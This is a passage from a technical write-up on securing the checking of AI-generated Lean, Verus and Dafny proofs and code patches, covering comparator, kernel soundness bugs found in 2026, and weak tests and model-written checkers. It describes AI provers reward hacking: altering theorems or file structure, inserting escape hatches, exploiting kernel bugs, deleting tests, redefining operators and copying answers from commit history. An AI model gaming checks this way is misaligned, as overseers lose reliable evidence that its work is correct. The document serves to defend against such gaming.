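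One adds unproved assumptions, for example as axioms. The other three affect how Lean processes the file: the first ends the file before the theorem, the second changes Lean's syntax or processing code, and the third uses modifiers that bypass safety checks.

Listing the axioms a proof uses would help little against the first five patterns. The proof of the altered theorem may be complete and use no suspicious axioms, so the harness has to compare the theorem's statement and its definitions with the originals.

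The team wrote a small parser that compares the structure of the whole file with the original problem. They fixed the reward, resumed training from step 80, and compared the two models on 1,024 training problems.

| Checks passed | Flawed reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof compiles | 1,003 | 715 |
| Theorem also matches | 999 | 702 |
| File structure also matches | 286 | 499 |

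For the model trained on the flawed reward, 713 of the 999 proofs that passed the old checks failed the new one. The old comparison of the theorem caught only four proofs, because most of the cheating did not change the theorem's text. The repaired reward reduced the problem, but 203 of the second model's 702 proofs still failed. These figures depend on the team's parser, which could miss a form of cheating or flag a legitimate proof.

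### Why a word search is weaker than inspecting the finished proof

The simplest way to look for escape hatches is to search the candidate's text for words such as `sorry` and `axiom`. This search can flag a harmless comment that mentions `sorry`, and it can miss a forbidden word in an imported file that nobody searched. In the `apply?` cases, the source never contained `sorry` because Lean inserted the placeholder itself. Redefined concepts are even harder to find this way, since the file may contain only words that legitimate proofs also use.

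The finished proof is better evidence than the source text, because Lean has already expanded abbreviations, resolved names and inserted whatever its tactics generated. The harness can then check what the theorem depends on, however the author wrote the proof.

Verus, like Dafny, relies on a solver and leaves no such proof to inspect, so its users have to check the source. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) does this for a pipeline in which language models prove properties of distributed systems. It requires two further checks because Verus can report zero errors for a proof that assumes its own conclusion.

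The first check parses the original task and the candidate, then compares them. Function signatures, preconditions, postconditions, specification functions and executable code must match. The model may add proof or specification items but may not delete anything.

The second check rejects any *trust marker* that appears in the candidate but not in the original task. Trust markers, which include `admit`, `assume`, `external_body` and `axiom`, make Verus accept something without proof. Markers already in the task are allowed, because the task's author may have had good reason to trust those facts. The check also covers markers that the model imports under another name or generates with a macro, which a search for direct uses could miss.

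This is much stronger than a word search, but it still depends on knowing every marker. A new version of Verus could add one that isn't on the list. The design for `Largest` avoids this by allowing a fixed list of language features and rejecting everything else.

Source checks are also useful in Lean for features that matter only when a program runs. The documentation of *SafeVerify*, a tool for checking Lean proofs, suggests scanning the source for `implemented_by` and `extern`, which links a definition to outside code. The tool works on compiled files, where both are hard to detect.

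### Keeping the candidate away from the checker

Inspecting a finished proof helps only if the inspection is trustworthy. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of open problems posed by Paul Erdős, describes three ways a declaration can enter Lean's environment without a valid kernel check. An option can switch the check off, code that runs during the build can insert the declaration directly, or a buggy tactic can produce a bad proof.

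A declaration that skipped Lean's kernel need not depend on any unusual axiom, because Lean may have recorded it as an ordinary theorem. *AXLE* (2026), a paper on a cloud service for Lean, gives an example. The service's proof checker assumes that every declaration went through the kernel, so it accepts a proof of `False` in a test case from the tool lean4checker that breaks this assumption.

The control is *kernel replay*, in which a separate process passes each finished declaration through the kernel again from a clean state. lean4checker does this and rejects the test case. The harness should then read the axiom list from the replayed declarations, as SafeVerify does, because the candidate's build may have tampered with the original environment.

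The model that writes a proof must also be unable to record whether the proof passed. In TLA-Verus, the prover, a reviewing model and the program that merges finished proofs run under three separate Linux accounts. The prover can request a merge, but only the merging program can carry it out, and only after the latest version has passed both the mechanical checks and the review. The results go into a signed record that the prover can read but not change. Each entry includes a checksum of the previous one, so the merging program would detect a deleted entry.

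### How comparator checks a Lean proof

Comparator, the tool that LeanEval relies on, combines most of these controls. Suppose a trusted file, `Challenge.lean`, contains the theorem `same_largest` with `sorry` in place of the proof. The model supplies `Solution.lean`, which repeats the theorem and proves it. Lean's documentation for comparator describes these steps:

1. Comparator builds the challenge in a sandbox. The build can read the whole file system, but it can write only to the project's build folder and the system's device folder.
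2. A program named lean4export converts the compiled challenge into an export format, in a sandbox without write access to the build folder.
3. Comparator builds and exports the solution in the same way, in separate sandboxed steps.
4. It checks that the statement and every declaration used in it are the same in both exports. For `same_largest`, these include the definitions behind `Int` and `≤`. It always compares the basic declarations that the kernel treats specially, too.
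5. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms listed in the configuration file.
6. It replays the solution through Lean's kernel.

The export step is needed because comparator's developers avoid loading Lean's compiled files. Lean maps these files directly into memory, so a sophisticated attacker could build one to attack the checking program.

Step 4 deals with the five LongCat patterns that change a statement's meaning, including those that leave its text alone.

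Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend comparator but write that it does not address the `apply?` fault. However, comparator's documented steps should catch both forms of that fault. If Lean drops the theorem, the solution contains no theorem to compare with the challenge. If Lean keeps the theorem with a hidden placeholder, the proof depends on `sorryAx`, which is not a permitted axiom.

#### The six assumptions

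Comparator's guarantees hold only under six stated assumptions. The documentation doesn't describe every consequence of breaking them, so parts of the right-hand column below are inferred from how the tool works.

| Assumption | What can go wrong if it is false |
|---|---|
| The operator controls or trusts the challenge's imports and the build settings | The trusted theorem may use altered definitions, so a valid proof establishes the wrong claim |
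| Nobody has already compiled the solution, or another hostile file, in this environment | Code from that build may have changed the challenge, so comparator checks against an easier theorem |
| The programs landrun (the sandbox) and lean4export are installed where comparator looks for them | The check cannot run, or it runs a different program with the same name |
| landrun works on this system, and the solution cannot escape from it | Submitted code may alter files outside the sandbox, including the checker |
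| Lean's kernel is correct | The kernel may accept an invalid proof (an optional second kernel reduces this risk) |
| The user running comparator has no special privileges | Code that escapes may take over the whole machine |

An ordinary repair loop can easily break the second assumption. A model that tests its proof before submitting it has already compiled the solution, so the assumption is false if comparator then runs in the same folder. FrontierMath Erdős avoids this by using two containers without network access. The model works in one, with full command-line access, and comparator checks the submission in the other, which has a clean copy of Lean.

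The first assumption also covers downloaded files. Operators often download a compiled copy of Mathlib to save time, which the documentation allows only if they trust that nobody has changed the definitions in that copy.

### Comparator, SafeVerify and lean4checker

The three tools answer different questions, so a pass from one can't stand in for a pass from another.

| | lean4checker | SafeVerify | Comparator |
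|---|---|---|---|
| Replays declarations through the kernel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compares the theorem with a trusted one | No | Yes | Yes |
| Restricts axioms | No | Three standard axioms, unless the user edits the script | A list in the configuration file |
| Builds the candidate in a sandbox | No | No, the user has to arrange it | Yes |
| What it reads | Compiled files | Compiled files | Exported data |

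lean4checker is useful for detecting declarations that bypassed the kernel. But *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures about integer sequences, notes that it certifies only that an environment is sound. A solution that proves a different theorem would pass.

SafeVerify adds the comparison and the axiom check. It also rejects definitions marked `unsafe` or `partial`, which could otherwise satisfy a programming task with an infinite loop. By default it replays only the two files it compares, so finding a fault in an imported file requires a separate check, such as lean4checker's option to replay imports.

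SafeVerify also has a subtler gap. If the trusted file contains an unfinished function and a complete one that calls it, SafeVerify treats both as open, so the submission can change the body of the complete function too. Comparator instead requires the challenge's author to list each open definition by name.

OEIS Open checked submissions with SafeVerify and then with comparator. Comparator confirmed every solution that SafeVerify had accepted, except those to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect. It also verified two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because SafeVerify ran out of resources. A harness should record a check that runs out of resources as inconclusive. Future versions of the benchmark will use comparator.

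For a new Lean pipeline, comparator is the better default, because it isolates the build and makes the user name every open definition. SafeVerify is still useful for older work, because its developers maintain versions for several earlier Lean releases, including one for checking DeepSeek-Prover-V2's miniF2F solutions.

### What a pass still leaves open

When comparator succeeds, the solution proves the same formal statement as the challenge, uses only permitted axioms, and has a proof that Lean's kernel accepts. A bug in the kernel could still cause it to accept an invalid proof.

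A proof that passes the check also may not cover the program that someone runs. Suppose a model writes `Largest` in Lean and proves it correct. The proof is about the function's definition, but `implemented_by` can make the compiled program run different code. The compiled function could then return a wrong answer even though the proof is valid and uses only standard axioms. If the user plans to run the function, the harness needs to ban such features in the source and test the compiled program.

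Finally, a proof that adds no assumptions can still be worthless if the system it describes cannot do anything. Strelbytska and colleagues tried to verify that a public design for a leader election protocol never allows two computers to be leaders in the same term. The prover first claimed that this was false and offered a ten-step counterexample, but the reviewing model found that the rules did not permit the first step. The prover then completed a proof, which showed that in any group of two or more computers, none can ever become a candidate, so there is never a leader at all. The proof is valid, and no check for hidden assumptions would have rejected it, because the fault was in the design.

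## When the proof checker itself has a bug

Comparator's guarantees assume that Lean's kernel is correct. But according to VulnCheck's security advisory *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, the kernel had a *soundness bug* in every version of Lean before 4.32.2, which came out on 28 July 2026. A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement, and people usually demonstrate one with a proof of `False`.

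Rocq, the proof assistant AutoRocq relies on, has had the same problem. In March 2026, a search with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of `False` in Rocq. Comparator works only on Lean proofs, so it could not have stopped them. Tu and colleagues' argument that a model's wrong output fails to verify holds only if the model does not trigger such a bug.

### Lean's bugs in 2026

The table lists the year's main Lean bugs in order. All the finders used language models, which a hostile submitter could also use.

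| Date | Where the fault was | Who found it | Fix | Would comparator have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Runtime: memory for arrays | Kiran Gopinathan, with Claude | Proposed in April | No, because the proofs were valid |
| 22 July | Kernel: stray variables in definitions | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.32.1 | Yes |
| 28 July | Kernel: nested data types | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | 4.32.2 | Only with an up-to-date NanoDa as second kernel |
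| 21 August | Kernel: stored comparisons | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | 4.33.1 | Only with NanoDa |
| 21 August | Kernel: recognising propositions | Daniel Selsam, with internal models | 4.33.1 | No, even with NanoDa |
| 21 August | Runtime: counting references | Daniel Selsam, with internal models | 4.33.1 | Probably only with NanoDa |
| September | Compiled code: slicing text | A security company, with GPT-5.6 | 4.34.0 | Yes |

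A test of lean-zip, a verified file compression program, revealed the April bug. Gopinathan describes the test on his blog, To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, in the post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for data under one gigabyte. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn the code was verified and give up early, then had it attack the program.

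Over about 19 hours, the attack ran lean-zip on nearly 106 million generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting library that every compiled Lean program uses. A malformed archive could make the runtime reserve far too little memory for the data it was about to read. The attack also found a crash in the part of lean-zip that reads archive headers, which nobody had verified. Comparator would have correctly passed lean-zip's proofs, because they are about lean-zip's definitions and not the C++ code underneath.

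The first July bug was the least serious for pipelines. According to Lean's notes on release 4.32.1 (2026), exploiting it requires malicious code running in the same process as the kernel, and such code already has more direct ways to get an invalid proof accepted. The bug does not affect Comparator, which never runs the candidate's code in the process that replays the proof.

#### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

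On 25 July, Kumar published a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. According to the conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by three and add one when it is odd. The proof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of NanoDa accepted it.

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explained the bug in a postmortem that skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a thread on the forum Tildes. Lean users can define data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The kernel handles these by building a simpler helper type. If the outer type had a parameter that none of its fields used, the helper type left that parameter out, and the kernel never checked what the user had supplied for it.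 Lean's front end does check it, so an exploit has to send the definition directly to the kernel.

NanoDa did check that spot, but because of an unrelated bug, it did not verify the type name in expressions that read a field from a structure. In the spot that Lean's kernel ignored, the disproof put an expression that the old NanoDa wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had independently reported the NanoDa bug, and it was fixed a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report.

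On 28 July, Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later. Comparator's other checks would not have helped. The proof of `False` in VulnCheck's advisory depends on no axioms, so its axiom list looks clean. Lean's release notes for 4.32.2 (2026) confirm that the exploit works through comparator.

VulnCheck rates the bug as medium severity, at 6.8 out of 10, partly because an attacker has to get someone to build a project or import a hostile package. That requirement gives little protection to a pipeline that builds every file a model sends it. The bug was added to the public catalogue of vulnerabilities on 20 August (Lutra Security, *CVE-2026-72844*, 2026).

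#### The August and September bugs

Lean's developers then checked the kernel more widely. The release notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026) list five soundness bugs, including the two from July. Of the five, the Collatz bug and a fault in recognising when a type might be a proposition affected users of comparator.

Eleven days later, release 4.33.1 fixed three more bugs, all of which Selsam had reported. Lean's notes on release 4.34.0 (2026) stress that triggering any of the three requires a deliberately constructed input. The bugs therefore matter to anyone who checks untrusted proofs, but hardly to people checking their own work.

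In the first, the kernel recorded which expressions it had found equal, and if it had matched a with b and b with c, it treated a and c as equal without checking them. This is unsafe because the kernel's equality test misses some equalities. The result of one check could therefore depend on which checks came before it. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, affected versions made the same mistake when they replayed the exported proof, so replay through the same kernel is no protection. NanoDa rejected both known exploits.

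In the second case, the kernel failed to recognise some propositions, so it skipped a safeguard. According to Lean's release notes for 4.33.1 (2026), NanoDa also accepted that proof of `False`, but the developers believe that Lean4Lean, another outside kernel, does not have the bug.

The third bug was in Lean's runtime, which counts the references to each object. On machines with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make the counter overflow and corrupt the kernel's memory. NanoDa does not use Lean's runtime, so the bug did not affect it.

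*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes the September case, which needed no kernel bug. The logical definition of a text-slicing function disagreed with its compiled version. For extreme positions, one returned an empty text and the other returned the whole text. The tactic `native_decide` trusts compiled code, so this mismatch was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's developers merged a fix for a memory error about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch within five days.

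Comparator would reject this proof unless the operator had permitted the extra axiom it depends on. Lean generated that axiom and named it after the theorem, rather than using `Lean.ofReduceBool`, the usual sign of trust in compiled code. A harness that accepts only the three standard axioms would therefore reject the proof, but one that bans `Lean.ofReduceBool` by name would not.

### What a second kernel adds

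A second kernel checks the same proof with different code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual argument for this: programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. This is a good argument for honest proofs, but the Collatz disproof got past both kernels by using a different bug in each within a single proof.

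The protection a second kernel gives depends on what it shares with the first. Lean4Lean had the Collatz bug because its treatment of data types is a port of the official kernel's. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes a fork of NanoDa with one extra shortcut, so running that fork alongside NanoDa adds little protection. By contrast, kiota's developer wrote it from scratch, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"*.

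Checkers with separate source code can still depend on the same software. Carneiro wrote Lean4Lean in Lean, so it presumably uses the same runtime as the official kernel, and the reference-counting bug may well have affected it too. Lean also uses GMP, an external library for large numbers, and versions of GMP before 6.3.0 have bugs that can produce wrong results in rare cases. A kernel that does not use GMP would catch these errors.

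Adding more kernels doesn't protect against a mistake in the data they all receive. If the theorem is the wrong one, every kernel will accept a valid proof of it. The kernels also share the program that exports the proof, so a bug there can affect all of them.

#### Why the failure rates do not multiply

Suppose each of two kernels accepts one in a million wrong proofs. It is tempting to multiply:

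10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹²

This is correct if wrong proofs arrive at random and the kernels fail independently. Neither condition holds when someone can search for a wrong proof that both kernels accept. The searcher needs to find only one, and both kernels will then accept it every time, however rare such proofs are among all wrong proofs.

A more useful question is how likely each kernel is to contain a bug that the search can find and exploit. Suppose this chance is 1 in 10 for each kernel, the bugs arise independently, and any two of them can be combined in one proof, as happened with Collatz. Then

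P(false pass) = 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100

which is ten billion times the first answer. If the kernels share code or design, a bug in one makes a bug in the other more likely. With a chance of 1 in 2 for the second kernel once the first has a usable bug, the result is

P(false pass) = 1/10 × 1/2 = 1/20

Nobody knows the real values, and these are only for illustration. In both cases the second kernel lowers the risk from 1 in 10, so it is worth running, but the risk remains far above one in a trillion.

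Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Collatz fix, suggested that people found the two bugs so close together because models had become strong enough to find them. If he is right, a new model could expose weaknesses in several kernels within weeks of its release, which is another reason to doubt their independence.

### Many kernels or a smaller one

De Moura's answer to the Collatz case is to have more independent kernels and to test them more, in the open. Lean's developers have promised to invest in both. His postmortem describes the fault as an error in the implementation, not in Lean's logic, so another implementation can avoid it. He also argues that checking with an independent kernel still works if users keep both kernels current, because the disproof needed two distinct bugs.

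Much of that testing happens in public on the Lean Kernel Arena, which runs many kernels on the same set of valid and invalid proofs. By late November 2026, its list included kernels in Rust, Lean and assembly language, and NanoDa rejected all 97 of the proofs that a sound kernel should reject. On the test for the stored-comparison bug, 12 of the 18 listed programs rejected the bad proof and four accepted it. One of those four was an old official kernel, and another, judging by its name, only reads the file. These tests are good at keeping old bugs from coming back, but a perfect score is little evidence that a kernel has no undiscovered bugs. Sonanoda had a perfect score for rejecting invalid proofs when the suite contained only 49 of them.

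The opposing view is that a kernel should do less. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, responded to the Collatz case on his blog, Machine Logic, in a post titled *Why is it all in the kernel?* He acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and that another could appear tomorrow.

Isabelle comes from a tradition that began with Edinburgh LCF, a proof system from the 1970s. As Paulson (2012) recounts in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle*, LCF made "theorem" a protected data type. Only the functions that implement the basic inference rules can create a value of that type, so a buggy tactic cannot produce a false theorem.

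The 2026 bugs give this view some support. Besides applying basic rules, Lean's kernel expands nested data types, generates recursion rules for each new type, stores past comparisons and calculates with large numbers. The Collatz bug was in the expansion of nested types, and the stored-comparison bug corrupted the generation of recursion rules. If a program outside the kernel expanded nested types and had to justify the result using simpler rules, a mistake there would cause the kernel to reject a proof instead of accepting a false theorem.

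But a smaller kernel would not have prevented every bug in the table. Recognising a proposition is basic to Lean's logic, so even a very small Lean kernel has to do it. Moving work out of the kernel could also make checking slower, and Lean's existing libraries rely on what the kernel does now. LCF's design has another drawback for verification pipelines. The system did not have to keep whole proofs, which its creators saw as an advantage because proofs took up scarce memory, but a second checker needs a stored proof to check.

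Lean's developers have so far added checks instead of removing features. Since August, the kernel has checked the recursion rules it generates, which would catch a rule that does not match its type. This makes the kernel larger but less dependent on the code that generates the rules.

Some developers are instead trying to prove their kernels correct. Carneiro found one soundness bug while proving parts of Lean4Lean correct. Two newer kernels, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). These proofs give a strong guarantee about the checking method, but the compiler, runtime and hardware can still fail, as the August runtime bug showed.

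A small kernel is also easier to reimplement independently, so the two approaches can support each other, and a pipeline builder does not have to settle which is better. A builder can run two existing kernels today and keep the proofs.

### Re-checking and withdrawing certificates

Lean's developers often fixed these bugs within hours, but the Collatz bug had been in every earlier version. Updating the kernel protects new verdicts and does nothing for old ones. A pipeline that issues lasting certificates therefore needs a procedure for both:

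1. Pin the exact version of each kernel, the exporter and the libraries under them, and follow the release notes for each. Lean 4.34.0, from September 2026, is the earliest stable release with all the July, August and September fixes in the table. NanoDa needs updating as well.
2. Require two kernels with as little shared code as possible, and record a pass only if both accept.
3. Store the exported proof and the trusted statement with their checksums, along with the list of permitted axioms and every version number.
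4. After a soundness fix in any of these tools, suspend the certificates that relied on an affected version and run the stored proofs through the repaired one.
5. Renew the certificates that pass. Withdraw those that fail, and tell everyone who relied on them.

The history of one certificate might look like this:

```text
theorem     same_largest
statement   checksum of the trusted export
proof       checksum of the stored export

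22 July     Lean 4.32.1 accepts, NanoDa accepts      pass
28 July     soundness fix announced for Lean         suspended
29 July     Lean 4.32.2 accepts, new NanoDa accepts  pass renewed
```

Storing the export matters because the Lean source may stop compiling for reasons unrelated to soundness. Release 4.33.0, for example, changed how Lean compares some types, which can stop tactics from working in older proofs. An export avoids this because Lean has already run the tactics. It also contains no code that runs during checking, so a re-check does not give a hostile candidate a second chance to attack the machine. The export format can change too, so operators should keep a copy of the tools that read the stored export.

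A valid proof can fail a re-check because it exceeds one of the kernel's limits. Since 4.33.0, the kernel has had a fixed limit on recursion depth, and since 4.33.1 it has rejected numbers larger than 128 MB unless the operator raises the limit. The harness should record either kind of failure as inconclusive and leave the certificate suspended until someone has read the message and, if appropriate, rerun the check with a higher limit.

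Withdrawing a certificate does not show whether the theorem is true. For example, a failed disproof of the Collatz conjecture does not make the conjecture more likely to be true. But the withdrawal affects any later result that used the theorem, so the record has to show which certificates depend on which. Operators should keep withdrawn certificates and mark them as withdrawn, because someone may still have a copy.

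Re-checking is usually quick. Kiota can re-check all of Mathlib in about 37 minutes. Very large proofs are harder, such as the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which has about 17 million lines of Lean. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who found the proof with Claude, released it on 20 November 2026, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day.

According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), two comparison tools confirmed that the statement matches Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis. All 175,187 modules passed a replay through Lean's kernel, the five main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms, and both NanoDa and con-leche accepted the full export. But on 22 November, a day after the certification, the official kernel's check of the full export and an end-to-end check were still running, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026).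 The completed checks are strong evidence, but a fail-closed pipeline that required every check would have recorded "inconclusive" until the last one finished.

Dafny doesn't produce a proof of `Largest` that the operators can store, but they can save the program, the approved specification and the settings, and run Dafny again after a fix to Dafny, Boogie or Z3. This is weaker than replaying a proof, because a new version of Z3 may time out on a correct program that the old one verified. The certificate then stays suspended until someone finds invariants that the new version can prove.

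## Tests and language-model judges as checkers

Most of the 2026 kernel bugs mattered only for inputs that someone had built to trigger them. Tests and language-model judges can pass wrong work that nobody designed to fool them, so anyone who relies on them has to measure how often they fail. Two rates matter:

false-pass rate = P(pass | the candidate is wrong)

false-reject rate = P(reject | the candidate is right)

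Neither a checker's false-pass rate nor its false-fail rate means much alone. For example, a checker that rejects everything has a false-pass rate of zero. Both rates also depend on the candidates used to measure them, so a rate measured on short exercises may not hold for patches to a large program.

### Inputs that nobody tried

The table shows how four wrong versions of `Largest` do on four test lists.

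| Wrong version | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | −5, −2, −9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the first element | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Returns the last element | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Starts with `m := 0` and `n := 0` | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Stops one element early | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |

The last two lists together catch all four faults, while the first two miss two. A test can run every line of a program and still miss a fault. The list 1, 3, 2 runs every line of the version that starts with `m := 0`, but that version still passes because its fault shows only when every number is negative.

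In the SWE-bench benchmark, a model receives a description of a bug or missing feature in a real software project, along with the project's code, and writes a patch. The patch succeeds if it passes the tests from the developers' own change. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems that software engineers screened in 2024.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for the benchmark and used them to recheck 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of these patches, which came from 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

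The tests were built in two stages. First, a model wrote tests for lines that the developers' patch affects but existing tests never ran. Then a model wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed every test so far, and wrote further tests to catch them.

In one example from Django, a web framework, a patch had to give a database password to another program through a setting that accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so 25 patches passed without converting other types to text. They failed a new test with passwords of other types, such as numbers.

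Those 25 patches are wrong only if someone required numeric passwords to work, and the task description, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention numeric passwords. The model that wrote the tests could also see the developers' patch, so some tests may reject patches that differ from it but are still correct. Yu and colleagues added steps to loosen such tests, but the 19.78% is better read as an estimate than as a count of proven faults.

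*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of how people validate patches and warns of the same trade-off: more tests can expose missed faults but can also reject valid alternatives. In one study it cites, 45 of 177 patches judged correct had different code from the developers' versions, and some changed different parts of the program.

### Expected results that are wrong

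A test can also require something that the specification does not. A test of `Largest` that calls a helper function named `MaxSoFar` would reject every correct program without that helper. A test that expects 0 for an empty list would check behaviour that was deliberately left out of the specification.

OpenAI found both kinds of fault in SWE-bench Verified. Its engineers audited 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in the tests or the description:

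- In 35.5%, the tests enforce details of the implementation. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions, so a correct patch with another name fails immediately.
- In 18.8%, the tests check extra functionality. In one case the developers had fixed three issues at once. The description covers one of them, and the tests cover all three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

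OpenAI picked problems that its model struggled with, so the 59.4% rate applies only to the problems it audited. The faulty problems it found make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362.

OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

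Three of the four main faults tend to cause false rejects: tests that are too strict, descriptions that omit requirements, and descriptions that mislead. The fourth, tests that check too little, causes false passes. The engineers chose this fault as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents chose it for 4.1%, so even careful reviewers disagree about when a test is too weak.

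The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on these tasks. If 27% to 34% of the tasks are broken, at least 8% to 14% of all tasks are both broken and passed. A model could pass a broken task because the tests check too little, it guessed an unstated detail, or it had seen the answer. OpenAI has a stake in these findings because strict tests lower its own models' scores, but it published specific examples for SWE-bench Verified that outsiders can check.

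### Tests that the candidate can see or change

A model can pass a test because it already knows the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some SWE-bench Verified problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not specify, and the model recalled it in its reasoning from the project's release notes.

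The model may also find the answer in its working folder. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. A harness can prevent this by giving the model a copy of the code without its history.

A repair loop reveals tests gradually. Each time the harness reports which tests failed, the model gets some information about them, and the next candidate fits them a little better. Only tests that the pipeline runs after its selection is final are independent evidence, so Wu and colleagues separate them from the tests that influence which candidate it selects.

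Models also change tests. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) cites an experiment in which the tests contradicted the specification, so agents could pass only by taking a shortcut. Some agents deleted tests, and others redefined operators. A harness can guard against deletion by taking the test files from a clean copy, as LeanEval does with its theorem files.

If the candidate runs the tests, it can affect the result even when the test files are clean. Wu and colleagues describe an early repair system for PHP in which the patched interpreter helped to judge its own tests. For `Largest`, a trusted program should run the compiled candidate in a separate process and compare the returned numbers itself.

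### When a model writes the checker

Writing tests is slow, so many pipelines give that job to a model too. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how well this works on 222 tasks that involve calling tools, changing the state of a simulated service, or patching code. For each task, the model sees only what someone solving it would see and writes a program that returns pass or fail for any proposed solution. The benchmark then runs these programs on hidden solutions, 1,566 right and 3,427 wrong. The wrong ones include 798 attacks, which exploit gaps in a check or fake a sign of success.

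The table shows five of the 19 models, averaged over tasks.

| Model that wrote the checkers | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 0.8% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 3.7% |

Across all 19 models, the checkers accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of right solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of wrong ones. The rejection figures look reassuring, but many checkers earned them by rejecting everything. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, such checkers caused 88% to 96% of the false rejects. They therefore rank models by a score that gives no credit for this:

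score = right solutions accepted (%) + wrong solutions rejected (%) − 100

A checker that always gives the same answer scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. GPT-6 Astra came first with 62.1.

Most models could have caught these useless checkers by running each one on a single correct solution. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra left a permitted read-only query out of its list of operations a solution may use, so its checker rejected all nine correct solutions. The model had tried to test the checker on its own solution, but it ran out of its allowance for running code and submitted the checker anyway.

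A checker can also pass its self-tests and still be wrong. For a Django task, the model wrote a checker that rejected changes to certain files, although the task allowed them. The checker's self-tests passed because they all patched a different file. The model had made the same assumption in the checker and in its tests. Exposing such an assumption requires testing the checker on a correct solution that looks different from the expected one. Yin and colleagues recommend this but did not measure how much it helps.

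#### A second model as tester

Sion and April tested whether a model starting with a fresh context would find faults that the builder's tests missed. The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote three small Python services and its own tests from written specifications. The same model then wrote new tests without seeing the builder's conversation. It worked from the specification alone at first and read the code later. Sion and April registered their main hypotheses before the runs and counted how many of 46 planted faults each set of tests detected, averaged over five runs.

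The builder's tests detected 85.1% of the faults, and the new tests detected 95.4%. The builder's code was all correct, but its tests had gaps. In one service, a key that prevents duplicate payments must belong to a user rather than to a login session. The builder implemented this correctly every time but never tested it, so a later change could have broken it unnoticed.

A new test can also be a *false oracle*, meaning that its expected result is wrong, so it fails on a correct program. Only 0.7% to 2.3% of the new tests were false oracles, depending on the set-up, and most of these required something the specification left open.

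Sion and April counted 323 tests as invalid, but 282 of them failed because of a fault in the harness, not the model. The harness called every test function without arguments, so every test that needed arguments crashed, even on the correct reference program. Sion and April noticed the fault only after the runs, although one of the builder's replies had correctly explained the crashes.

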